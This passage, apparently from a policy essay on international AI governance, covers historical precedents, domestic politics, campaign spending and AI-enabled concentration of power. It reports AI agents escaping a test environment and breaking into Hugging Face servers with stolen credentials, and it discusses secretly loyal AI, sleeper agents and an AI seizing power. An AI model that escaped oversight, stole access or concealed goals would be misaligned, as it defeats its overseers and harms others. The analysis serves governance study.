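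The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that specific disputes were the immediate causes of failure at the last three NPT review conferences. In 2015 the United States objected to a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to language about a Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied, and in 2026 the United States and Iran disagreed over references to Iran's nuclear programme. The failed 2026 draft contained no meaningful new steps on disarmament anyway, and the association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) blamed the five nuclear-weapon states for this. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) called the draft "very modest".

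States without nuclear weapons can do little to make the nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) disarm. They could threaten to leave, but if the treaty collapsed, their own neighbours might start building bombs. Many have joined a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has. The NPT has lasted for decades without its strongest members having to give up the weapons they asked everyone else to forgo.

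### Intelsat

The United States gave up more control over communications satellites. In August 1964 it and its partners founded the first global satellite network, which became Intelsat. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) lists nineteen original member countries and their quotas. Each member's quota set its share of the costs, the ownership and the votes. The United States had 61 percent, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. An American company, Comsat, held the US share and managed the system.

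With 61 percent of the votes, the United States could win any ordinary vote alone. But fourteen kinds of decision, including the choice of satellites, the main budgets and the prices, needed 12.5 votes more than the largest member had. Britain could supply these together with either France or West Germany, but France and West Germany had only 12.2 between them. No decision could pass against the United States, because all the other members together had only 39 votes.

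The agreement also kept the American share above half. New members could receive at most 17 percent combined, taken proportionally from existing members' shares, so the United States' 61 percent could fall only to 0.83 × 61 = 50.6 percent.

It lost that guarantee under the permanent *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), which took effect in February 1973. Each member's investment share was now based on its use of the satellites, so the American share would fall as other countries' traffic grew. No governor on the board could cast more than 40 percent of the votes, however much the governor's country used the system.

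A major decision needed approval from either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, however many votes they held. On a board of twenty, seventeen governors could therefore overrule the United States, which needed three allies to be sure of blocking a decision. A separate assembly gave each state one vote, but the board ran the system. An international staff under a director general was to take over the management.

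The United States had several reasons to accept this. The 1964 agreement was explicitly temporary, and it committed the United States and the other members to seek a permanent one by 1970 that would give all of them a say in general policy. Foreign partners also shared the cost, and their 39 percent of the first $200 million came to $78 million.

It needed those partners' cooperation as well as their money, because a satellite link only works with a ground station at the other end, and in many countries a state telephone monopoly controlled the international lines. Users of a network that excluded those monopolies would have had few people to call, and the monopolies might have built a rival network.

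The United States also kept much of its advantage. Members shared the cost of satellites but not of developing rockets, so the United States did not have to give up control of the launchers. Contracts went to whoever offered the best equipment at the best price, which favoured American manufacturers at first. Votes depended on how much each member used the satellites, so the United States, as the largest user, still had the most influence.

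Intelsat could enforce compliance fairly easily because its members owned the satellites together and no ground station could connect without approval. It had 109 members by 1983 and remained an intergovernmental organisation until 2001, when its members privatised it. The Soviet Union stayed out during the Cold War and founded its own network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intelsat is evidence that a leading state will share control with allies who have something it needs, but it offers little evidence about whether such a state will share control with rivals.

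### The Montreal Protocol

In the 1980s a few companies made most of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. The American company DuPont was the largest producer. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut CFC production and use by about half, and in 1990 they agreed to end both.

DuPont's support helped bring about international rules on CFCs, but it came in stages. CFC producers at first opposed any regulation, according to the Rapid Transition Alliance, a network that studies fast social and economic change. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) attributes the rules partly to DuPont's pursuit of its economic interests, along with the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of domestic regulation. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and DuPont had promising substitutes. If only the United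 States had restricted CFCs, foreign companies could have kept selling them more cheaply than DuPont's expensive new product, but a global limit prevented this.

DuPont was still resisting deep cuts in March 1988, six months after governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, told US senators in a letter that the evidence did not call for "dramatic CFC emission reductions" (quoted in the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*). Later that month, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

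Joseph Glass, a DuPont division head, saw "a tremendous market potential" because 70 percent of the $3 billion in worldwide CFC sales, or about $2.1 billion, was about to disappear. The quotation comes from Greenpeace (1997), which was campaigning against the substitutes and so had a strong motive to choose it, but it fits Maxwell and Briscoe's account.

Poorer countries had no such products to sell, and they wanted affordable refrigerators. They received ten extra years to meet the limits and, from 1991, money from a Multilateral Fund. Industrialised countries pay into it according to the UN's scale of contributions, and countries qualify if they use less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that approves the grants. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental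 change* puts the fund's total grants at $4.5 billion, for 10,584 projects in 144 countries. That is about half of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

Governments report their production and trade each year, and the fund reviews each project before paying for it. Members also agreed not to trade CFCs with countries outside the protocol, which gave those countries a reason to join. By 2011 the 197 members had cut their use of ozone-depleting substances by about 98 percent, according to UNEP's *Success in the making* (2012). Some substitutes turned out to be strong greenhouse gases, so governments later extended the protocol to phase those down too. *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), from the environmental law institute IGSD, credits the protocol with putting the world on course to avoid 2.5°C of warming by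 2100.

### What the four cases can and cannot prove

| | Baruch Plan | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Intelsat | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the technology | The United States alone | Five states | Mainly the United States | A few companies, led by DuPont |
| What the strong gave up | Its bombs, but only at the end | Little beyond a promise to negotiate | Majority control, but not its rockets | A product that was becoming less profitable |
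| What the weak received | An offer of shared knowledge and plants | Civilian technology and some assurance about neighbours | Access, part-ownership and votes | Money, technology and extra time |
| How compliance was checked | International ownership of dangerous plants, plus inspections (proposed) | IAEA inspections of states without nuclear weapons | Joint ownership and approval of ground stations | Annual reports, reviews of grants and limits on trade |
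| How long it lasted | It never took effect | Since 1970 | 1964 to 2001, then privatised | Since 1989 |

The three agreements that lasted required little sacrifice from the strongest parties, or came to require little. The nuclear-weapon states kept their weapons, DuPont replaced one product with another, and the United States gave up votes in a system it still used more than anyone else. The Baruch Plan would eventually have required the United States to give up its most powerful weapon and the Soviet Union to give up any chance of building one. This fits the models in which a leader accepts only the limits that preserve its advantage.

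But four cases can't establish the pattern. The technology was concentrated in all of them, so testing whether concentration makes agreement more likely would require a comparison with technologies that many countries held. The US government or an American company was also among the leaders every time, so the outcomes may reflect American politics in those decades more than how leading powers generally behave.

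These cases are also well known because somebody made a serious proposal. Cases where leaders propose nothing leave few records, and if they are common, three successes out of four greatly overstates the chance of agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe treat even the Baruch Plan as a single observation whose outcome one large shock might have changed. They suggest learning more from how the negotiators reasoned than from the final result, though this works better for the American side because historians have written much less about the Soviet one.

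Single cases can still disprove sweeping claims. Intelsat disproves the claim that a leading state never gives up majority control, and the Baruch Plan disproves the claim that a monopolist can secure shared control just by offering it.

### Is AI too different?

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes three objections to the nuclear comparison. AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas nuclear technology's most important use is in weapons. AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium, which a few suppliers can withhold. A country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, while AI becomes more useful by degrees. The article describes the non-proliferation system as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can't get elsewhere.

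The second objection matters most for a treaty, and it is partly right. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, and smuggling to China has weakened the controls on them without erasing the American lead in compute. Hatz cites a study in which Baker argues that verifying compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear arms control if governments focus on chips and prepare the methods in advance.

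However, a limit on chips would be harder to maintain than one on plutonium. Eight kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous today as it was in 1970, but the Peace Research Center Prague points out that a significant quantity of compute "will always be a moving target", because algorithms improve. Suppose the compute needed for some dangerous capability falls threefold each year. After three years, a limit that once covered every dangerous project would be 27 times too high. Inspectors could lower it each year, but they would have to monitor many more data centres, most of them harmless.

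Civilian and military uses are also harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) accepts that both technologies depend on scarce physical inputs but says that AI has no equivalent of the sharp line between civilian and military nuclear programmes. The NPT's bargain depends on that line, because it lets inspectors allow a power station and forbid a bomb. A state that offered others "civilian" AI in return for restraint might be giving them much of the military capability too.

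Zaidi and Dafoe add that once a state can retaliate after any nuclear attack, more bombs add little to its security, so it can safely stop building them, whereas AI has no obvious point at which further advances stop adding much security. They also note that private companies do most AI development, and that people had already seen the destruction of Hiroshima when governments discussed the Baruch Plan. The leading AI powers might therefore find it harder to stop than the nuclear powers did, and face less public pressure to do so.

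Hatz responds to such objections by arguing that even when two technologies differ, an analogy between them can supply concepts, warn against mistakes and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The Baruch Plan's order of steps, for instance, is a warning for any treaty that would have the weaker side open its data centres first. This argument is a good reason to study nuclear history but a weak reason to copy nuclear institutions. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further and ranks the NPT and the IAEA among the strongest precedents for enforceable AI rules. That claim holds only if the technologies are alike in the ways that matter for inspection.

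Satellites avoided some of these problems because they were a commercial technology with many users. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better model for an international AGI project than the Manhattan Project, partly because AGI is similarly commercial. But Intelsat sold telephone and television links, which threatened no one's survival, and its main rival never had to trust it.

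The process was also slow. More than eight years passed between the temporary agreement and the permanent one, which could be far too long for AI. The temporary agreement, however, took effect on the day it opened for signature, because the United States could start with a majority and promise to renegotiate later. An AI leader could make the same promise. But the United States kept its promise partly because it still needed foreign ground stations when the time came to renegotiate, and a country whose AI had made its partners unnecessary would not have that reason to keep its own.

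## Can companies and wealthy individuals decide whether their government cooperates?

A company, Comsat, owned the American share of Intelsat, so every concession the US government made was also a concession by a business. An AI agreement would involve companies much more deeply. Five companies own 71 percent of the world's AI compute, and inspectors checking a limit on training would spend much of their time in those companies' data centres. A government might therefore want an agreement but be unable to deliver it.

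### What a leader can get accepted at home

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game. A leader bargains with foreign governments but also needs approval from groups at home, such as legislators, party allies and organised interests. The agreements that would get this approval make up the leader's "win-set". Two governments can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

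Putnam's main example is the 1978 Bonn summit, where West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies and the United States promised to let its oil prices rise to the world level. He argued that the governments would not have done this without the summit, but that each promise already had powerful supporters inside the government that made it. Foreign pressure helped those supporters win an argument they had been losing. AI negotiators might find similar allies, since American AI companies disagree about regulation.

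In the earlier bargaining example, any deal that gave the leading state between 0.72 and 0.92 of the benefits of AI left both states better off than a race. Suppose companies in the leading state can block any deal that gives it less than 0.85. The range shrinks to between 0.85 and 0.92, which makes a deal harder to reach but more favorable to the leading state. If the companies hold out for 0.95, no deal is possible. A narrow win-set can therefore help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that people at home will accept nothing less, but it makes failure more likely.

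Companies can have this effect with only a minority of senators on their side. A US treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so if all 100 vote, 34 can stop it. Presidents can make some agreements on their own authority, and the dialogue with China announced in September 2026 needed no vote. But a promise to admit foreign inspectors to private data centres would probably require Congress to pass a new law.

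Companies may also oppose a deal that is good for their country. Suppose an agreement would cost five companies $2 billion each, or $10 billion in total, and benefit the American public by $50 billion, or about $147 for each of about 340 million people. Each company has good reason to spend many millions of dollars opposing the agreement, while a citizen has almost no reason to spend anything supporting it. This is another example of Olson's logic, with the companies as the small group that can organise.

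### Which supporters a leader needs

Selectorate theory concerns an earlier step: whether a leader wants the agreement at all. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, define the selectorate as everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition as the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Leaders with small coalitions tend to give their supporters private rewards. Leaders with large coalitions have too many supporters to reward individually, so they put more effort into policies that benefit the public.

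Suppose a government has $1 billion, which could pay for an AI safety programme worth $100 to every citizen. A leader who depends on the support of 1,000 people could instead give each of them $1 million, which they would much prefer. If the leader depended on 100 million people, the money would come to only $10 each, so the programme would be the better way to keep their support. The two options are equally good for ten million supporters, because each would get $100 either way.

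Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested the theory on Tanzanian districts in *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*. Districts where the president needed a smaller winning coalition got more maize vouchers and road construction, which they class as private goods. Districts with larger coalitions got better access to health care and more electricity in homes. The pattern fits the theory, but the fit depends on how they classify the goods, and a road seems about as public as an electricity connection.

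A winning American presidential coalition has tens of millions of voters, so the theory, taken literally, predicts that presidents will favour AI rules that protect everyone. But a president may also need the large AI companies for economic growth and military technology. Most supporters in a small coalition are easy to replace, especially if the selectorate is large, so they settle for modest rewards. A company with a seventh of the world's AI compute is very hard to replace before the next election, so it can ask for much more.

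Putnam's two-level game predicts that governments will propose AI agreements and that companies will narrow or block them at the approval stage unless someone compensates them. Selectorate theory predicts that governments will rarely propose such agreements, because granting data-centre permits, defence contracts and relief from regulation does more to keep them in office. Under either theory, the easiest agreement to reach is one that also protects the largest companies, for example by limiting who else may train advanced models.

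Voters keep some power under both theories. A politician who needs both votes and company support will probably side with voters on issues that voters notice and with companies on the rest. If so, companies should have more influence over technical disclosure rules than over plans for a data centre next to a town.

### Campaign money

Super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 congressional elections, according to a tracker cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

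The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Together, these four people gave $75 million, almost as much as all the AI super PACs spent. The other network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

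| Race | Candidate | Spending by AI super PACs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Alex Bores | About $15 million for (Public First), over $8.1 million against (Leading the Future) | Lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham | $4.8 million for (groups linked to Leading the Future) | Lost |
| Florida 25th District | Scott Singer | $857,000 for (Public First) | Lost |
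| Florida 25th District | Jared Moskowitz | $260,000 for (Leading the Future) | Won |
| Montana 1st District | Aaron Flint | $590,000 for (Leading the Future) | Conceded |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts | $274,000 for (Public First) | Won |

Bores co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' spending on his race at $21.3 million, out of $50.7 million for all primaries. The figure for his race is slightly below the total in the table. Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

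After that primary, the networks mostly avoided close contests. Sledge reports that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, and attributes this to public anger over data centres and jobs. In South Carolina, Graham's opponent attacked her over the money, calling her "Data Center Darline". Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

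Most of the Republicans whom the networks backed in close races lost, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Democrats won control of Congress that night, so many of those candidates might have lost anyway. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) attributes the Democratic victories partly to anger over data centres. If that is right, this anger may have hurt the candidates more than the source of their money did.

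Election results also don't show the effect of threatened spending. Sledge says the networks are following the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that built up a huge fund and used it to punish politicians who opposed the industry's preferred rules. A state legislator who saw over $8 million spent against Bores may decide not to write an AI bill.

The industry could also spend far more than it did. Its $79 million total is less than Anthropic spent on compute in an average day in the third quarter of 2026. But if voters dislike the cause enough, more money may only draw more attention to it.

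### Lobbying, jobs and expertise

Companies also have less visible ways to influence policy. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to serve private interests over public ones. The experts mainly worried that capture would lead to weak regulation or none, or to rules that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others.

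In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, which means influencing which issues policymakers consider. Thirteen named advocacy, which includes lobbying, ten named influence over academic research, and nine named control of information. Seven mentioned influence through the media, and seven mentioned the status of industry figures, to whom officials may defer.

These numbers show how many experts raised each channel, not how much effect it had. The study also predates both super PAC networks. It is more useful as a list of things to look for than as a measure of capture, and newer evidence bears on several of them.

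The digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than 50 percent in four years, to $175 million in 2025, according to the London think tank Chatham House. That total covers much more than AI, and spending alone doesn't show influence. Clearer evidence comes from France and Germany, which successfully pushed to weaken the European Union's rules for foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses), citing competitiveness. Each country had a young AI company, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. This illustrates Putnam's two-level game, since the governments took a domestic industry's concerns into an international negotiation.

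Companies also hire people who know how government works. Fortune reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had hired Dan Driscoll, a former US Army secretary, two months after he resigned from the Pentagon. Such a hire can bring a company useful knowledge and contacts without any impropriety. The larger concern is that officials who hope for a similar job may be reluctant to offend a potential employer, and that reluctance is almost impossible to observe.

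Chatham House says that regulators can't hire enough technical staff to match AI companies and mostly lack the computing power to test frontier models independently, so they rely on what developers report or on access that developers grant voluntarily. Britain promised its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than the major private labs spend in a week.

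This gap matters for international agreements because a government can't credibly promise what it can't check. If US officials don't know what OpenAI's newest model can do, they can't assure China that the model is below an agreed limit.

Members of Congress had trouble getting such information in 2026. In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026) credited OpenAI with reporting the incident diligently, but said the incident showed that the US government has "a limited view" of frontier AI capabilities.

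In September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI when it had learned of other agent incidents and why it had not disclosed them. Representative Casar's office (2026) called the company's reply to an earlier letter "insufficient" because it did not include the logs Casar had requested. The reply did reveal serious security errors by OpenAI, but the company still chose which records to hand over.

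### The cryptography findings

While testing unreleased models in recent months, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The two companies announced this on 5 December 2026 in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when".

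The public learned of the findings in stages, a process that *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes as chaotic. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged organisations to move immediately to newer encryption, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The same day, the agency and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrencies fell sharply and cybersecurity shares rose while even experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was.

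The companies have good reasons for secrecy. Publishing a method of attack would help criminals and hostile states before banks and hospitals could replace their systems. Both companies say they will move their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027. They also argue that testing models before release gives defenders time to act, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses.

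But they are also withholding the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders can't check how promptly they told the government. When Anthropic separately announced that week that its unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards, independent cryptographers examined the attack and said it wasn't practical. Only a small circle of people can do the same for the weaknesses that the companies kept secret.

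The government had some power here, since it helped decide what the public would learn. But it learned of the weaknesses because two companies chose to look for them and report them. The joint statement mentions no other government, although people everywhere use the internet. Even if the companies and US officials made every decision well, other countries would have had to accept their judgement.

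### The OpenAI dismissals

A government that can't see inside a company may depend on the company's employees and outside auditors for information. In late September or at the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had also asked METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, to examine the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI.

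OpenAI says the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it has not published the details. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the incident.

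The three dispute this account. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not completed her request to remove it. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

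In a joint letter, they denied leaking safety concerns to the press and said they feared OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that twenty House Democrats then asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on the company's models until independent oversight exists.

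The public evidence isn't enough to determine who is right. A company may have legitimate reasons to dismiss staff who mishandle confidential information and to keep personnel files private. But employees who believe the researchers' account may become more careful about what they tell auditors, so governments could learn less from audits even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate.

### How governments can overrule companies

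A government can watch five developers much more easily than five hundred, so the companies in a concentrated industry are not necessarily in charge. On 29 September 2026, President Trump hosted representatives of the major American AI companies at the White House. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six of the companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed an accord on safety. Getting hundreds of developers to agree to the same text would have taken much longer.

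The accord's contents are less encouraging because its commitments, which include independent audits and stronger internal controls, are voluntary. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the result as a continuation of self-regulation. Having few companies made it easy to get signatures, but it also meant that the companies being regulated took part in the negotiations.

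Some developers have asked for rules with legal force. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most capable models, and Anthropic endorsed a California law on frontier AI in 2025. A company that wants to be careful may lose customers to one that doesn't, so it benefits if the law requires both to take the same precautions. In Putnam's terms, companies that support such rules widen their government's win-set.

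Companies that support regulation may also be acting out of self-interest. Licensing can keep out new competitors, and a company that already spends heavily on safety has less to lose from a rule requiring it. DuPont's support for limits on CFCs was also partly self-interested, but the resulting agreement still protected the ozone layer. So a company's motives matter less than whether the rule would bind the company as well as its rivals.

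Governments also have legal power when a company needs their permission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions before allowing OpenAI to restructure, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). The most important was that directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in decisions about safety and security. OpenAI needed their approval to change its legal form, but it doesn't need comparable approval from them each time it trains a new model.

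The US government has restricted Nvidia's chip sales to China, which shows that it can act against the commercial interest of one of its most valuable companies when it believes national security is at stake. But the restrictions were meant to preserve the American lead, so they don't show that the government would also overrule companies for an agreement with China. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on its AI companies when it can regulate them itself. If so, the absence of a binding agreement is weak evidence that companies prevented one.

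### China has fewer domestic vetoes

Chinese companies are much less able to block their government. In November 2020, regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group's share offering, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin. AI companies also readily complied with the government's order not to buy Nvidia's H20 chip. Companies can't fund a campaign against officials who displease them, and citizens have no national election in which to punish the government over AI.

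In a two-level game, this gives China's leaders a wider choice of agreements. They could accept limits on training without winning over a hostile legislature. The same freedom can weaken their bargaining position because, as Putnam observed, a dictatorship can't claim as convincingly as a democracy that domestic opposition rules out a concession. It also makes their promises less secure in one respect, since few people at home could stop them from abandoning an agreement later.

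Selectorate theory gives a less hopeful prediction. The coalition that keeps a Chinese leader in power probably numbers in the hundreds or thousands, so the theory predicts that the leader will favour private rewards over public goods such as a safer world. Gallagher and Hanson (2013) applied the theory to the survival of Communist regimes. The prediction may not hold for AI, because a global disaster would also harm the leader and the whole coalition, so even a leader who depends on very few supporters might want an agreement.

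According to Chatham House, the Chinese government can't accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. This is China's main objection, and it doesn't depend on companies' influence. A Chinese leader could order every developer in the country to comply with a treaty and still refuse to let foreigners check their compliance.

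## Could AI make partners and citizens unnecessary to those who control it?

Even a leader who needs the support of only a few hundred people depends on millions of others to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Those millions have some power because they could stop. 80,000 Hours points out that governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, since healthier and happier people work better, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. Companies bargain with their staff for similar reasons, and states bargain with allies whose soldiers or factories they need. AI that could do all this work would remove much of the reason to bargain.

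Suppose a government collects 100 a year in taxes, 80 of it from wages. A year-long general strike would cost it 80, so it should be willing to concede almost that much to avoid one. If the government could replace the strikers with AI systems for 10, a strike would cost it at most 10, and it would have no reason to concede more. Workers could then demand only an eighth as much, even if the country had become far richer.

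### Coups that need few human supporters

A coup normally needs soldiers to carry it out and officials to run the government afterwards. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power without that help. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to try, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

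One danger is that an institution's AI workforce could be loyal to whoever runs it. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, but whether a military robot refuses depends on how its developers trained it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robots in a hurry because of tensions with a rival power. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey his orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first. The robots might later obey an illegal order, even though nobody was planning a coup when the army bought them.

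An AI system could also be secretly loyal to one person, passing every test and appearing to respect the law while furthering that person's interests. The head of an AI company who had replaced most of its engineers with AI could have those systems build a hidden loyalty into their successors, which governments and armies might eventually use. Researchers have already shown that hidden goals are possible in a simple form by building "sleeper agents", demonstration models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. Hiding such a goal from a military's auditors would be much harder, unless the company's AI were far better than the auditors' own.

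AI could make partners and citizens unnecessary if a few executives or officials had exclusive access to the best systems. They could use these systems for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons research. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI project might run 1 billion to 10 billion copies of a human-level system, each working about five times a person's hours, which would be equivalent to 5 to 50 billion workers. The estimate assumes that the AI needs no more computation than a human brain. If it needed a hundred times as much, the copies would be equivalent to 50 to 500 million workers, still far more than the number of people in any army.

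All of this depends on AI much more capable than anything that existed in April 2025, when Forethought published the analysis. Singular and hidden loyalties would also matter only once governments and armies had handed important work to AI, and armies have good reasons to be cautious about that. 80,000 Hours adds that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. But past plotters needed many people to go along with them, and AI could remove that need, so the record is less reassuring.

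A plotter would also have to trust the AI. 80,000 Hours suggests that people who fear the AI might turn on them may not dare to use it. Forethought expects this fear to discourage them only if the AI plainly doesn't pursue the goals its makers intended. If the problem is hidden, the coup might succeed and the AI might then seize power for itself.

Several of the protections Forethought proposes would work by making someone plotting a coup need other people again. If an army buys its AI from several independent companies, and no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup, a plotter has to find accomplices.

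### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose their power while elections, courts and companies carried on as usual. 80,000 Hours describes a future in which AI companies provide most of a government's revenue. The government would then have little economic reason to serve its citizens and a strong one to serve the companies.

Drago and Laine (2025) named this problem in *The Intelligence Curse*. They compare it to the resource curse, in which some countries with abundant oil end up with worse governments. A government funded by oil needs the wells and fairly few workers. It gains little from educating everyone else, and it can use the oil money to pay police to suppress their complaints.

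The resource curse isn't inevitable. Norway was already a stable democracy when companies found large amounts of oil there in 1969, and its citizens have shared in the wealth. Retired people produce little and cost a great deal, but democratic governments generally treat them well, partly because they vote. Citizens who had lost their jobs to AI might keep their influence in the same way, as long as elections still decided who governed.

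80,000 Hours doubts that elections would be enough, because lobbying and misinformation could distort them and events might move too fast. If AI compressed ten years of change into one, Americans would live through 40 years' worth of change between presidential elections.

Voters also have to understand what is happening before they can object to it. People who want more power have a reason to hide what their AI can do, and fast progress would favour whoever had the best systems for making sense of it. Citizens and officials might come to rely on AI advisers that are biased towards the companies that built them, either by design or because nobody checked. Companies could also use AI to lobby legislators with arguments and offers of help tailored to each one.

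80,000 Hours uses an invented story to illustrate how these pressures might combine without anyone staging a coup. A company called Apex holds only three of the nine seats on a council that oversees American AI development, and it never gains a majority, but its systems also provide the council's data analysis. When the president proposes to block an Apex merger, economic models made for the council predict collapse and a Chinese victory, and the proposal fails.

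The story shows how such a process could work but isn't evidence that it will happen. 80,000 Hours considers the effects on information the least studied part of the problem, and accepts that people may already be quite good at resisting persuasion. Competition would help too, since someone who suspected one company's adviser could ask another's.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence even if nobody tried to take it from them, through decisions that may each be sensible for whoever makes them. For example, a company might replace its staff with AI because its competitors have done so. A government might come to depend on the taxes such companies pay, while its citizens get more of their news, advice and companionship from AI.

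Economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well partly because they could not run without people. These institutions also correct one another. Voters can make a government regulate companies, and workers can use their wages to support a political movement. If all the institutions stopped needing people at about the same time, these corrections would weaken at the same time too. Laws against coups wouldn't help, because nobody would be plotting one. Even the owners of the AI might have little choice, since an owner who slowed down could lose everything to a competitor.

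Other forces spread power. Competition between AI companies could keep giving ordinary customers better models, and capable older models are already cheap. 80,000 Hours suggests that AI could make direct democracy more practical by making it easier to combine many people's preferences. The people and institutions that have power today, including voters and the press, will try to keep it if they can see what is happening.

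### Could one country outgrow all the others?

AI could also weaken other countries' bargaining power. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether economic growth alone could give the leading state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world. The state wouldn't have to attack anyone or break international norms.

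Ordinary growth doesn't produce such a lead. If two economies both grow by 3 percent a year, one that starts twice as large stays twice as large. But an economy with AGI and capable robots could use its output to make more workers, which would produce more output and then still more workers. Davidson argues that growth would then keep accelerating and the larger economy would grow faster.

In a simple version, each economy adds output every year at a rate of 0.1 times the square of its current output. An economy that starts at Y₀ then has an output after t years of

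Y₀ / (1 − 0.1 × Y₀ × t).

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 3.33 | 1.25 | 73% |
| 4 | 10 | 1.67 | 86% |
| 4.9 | 100 | 1.96 | 98% |

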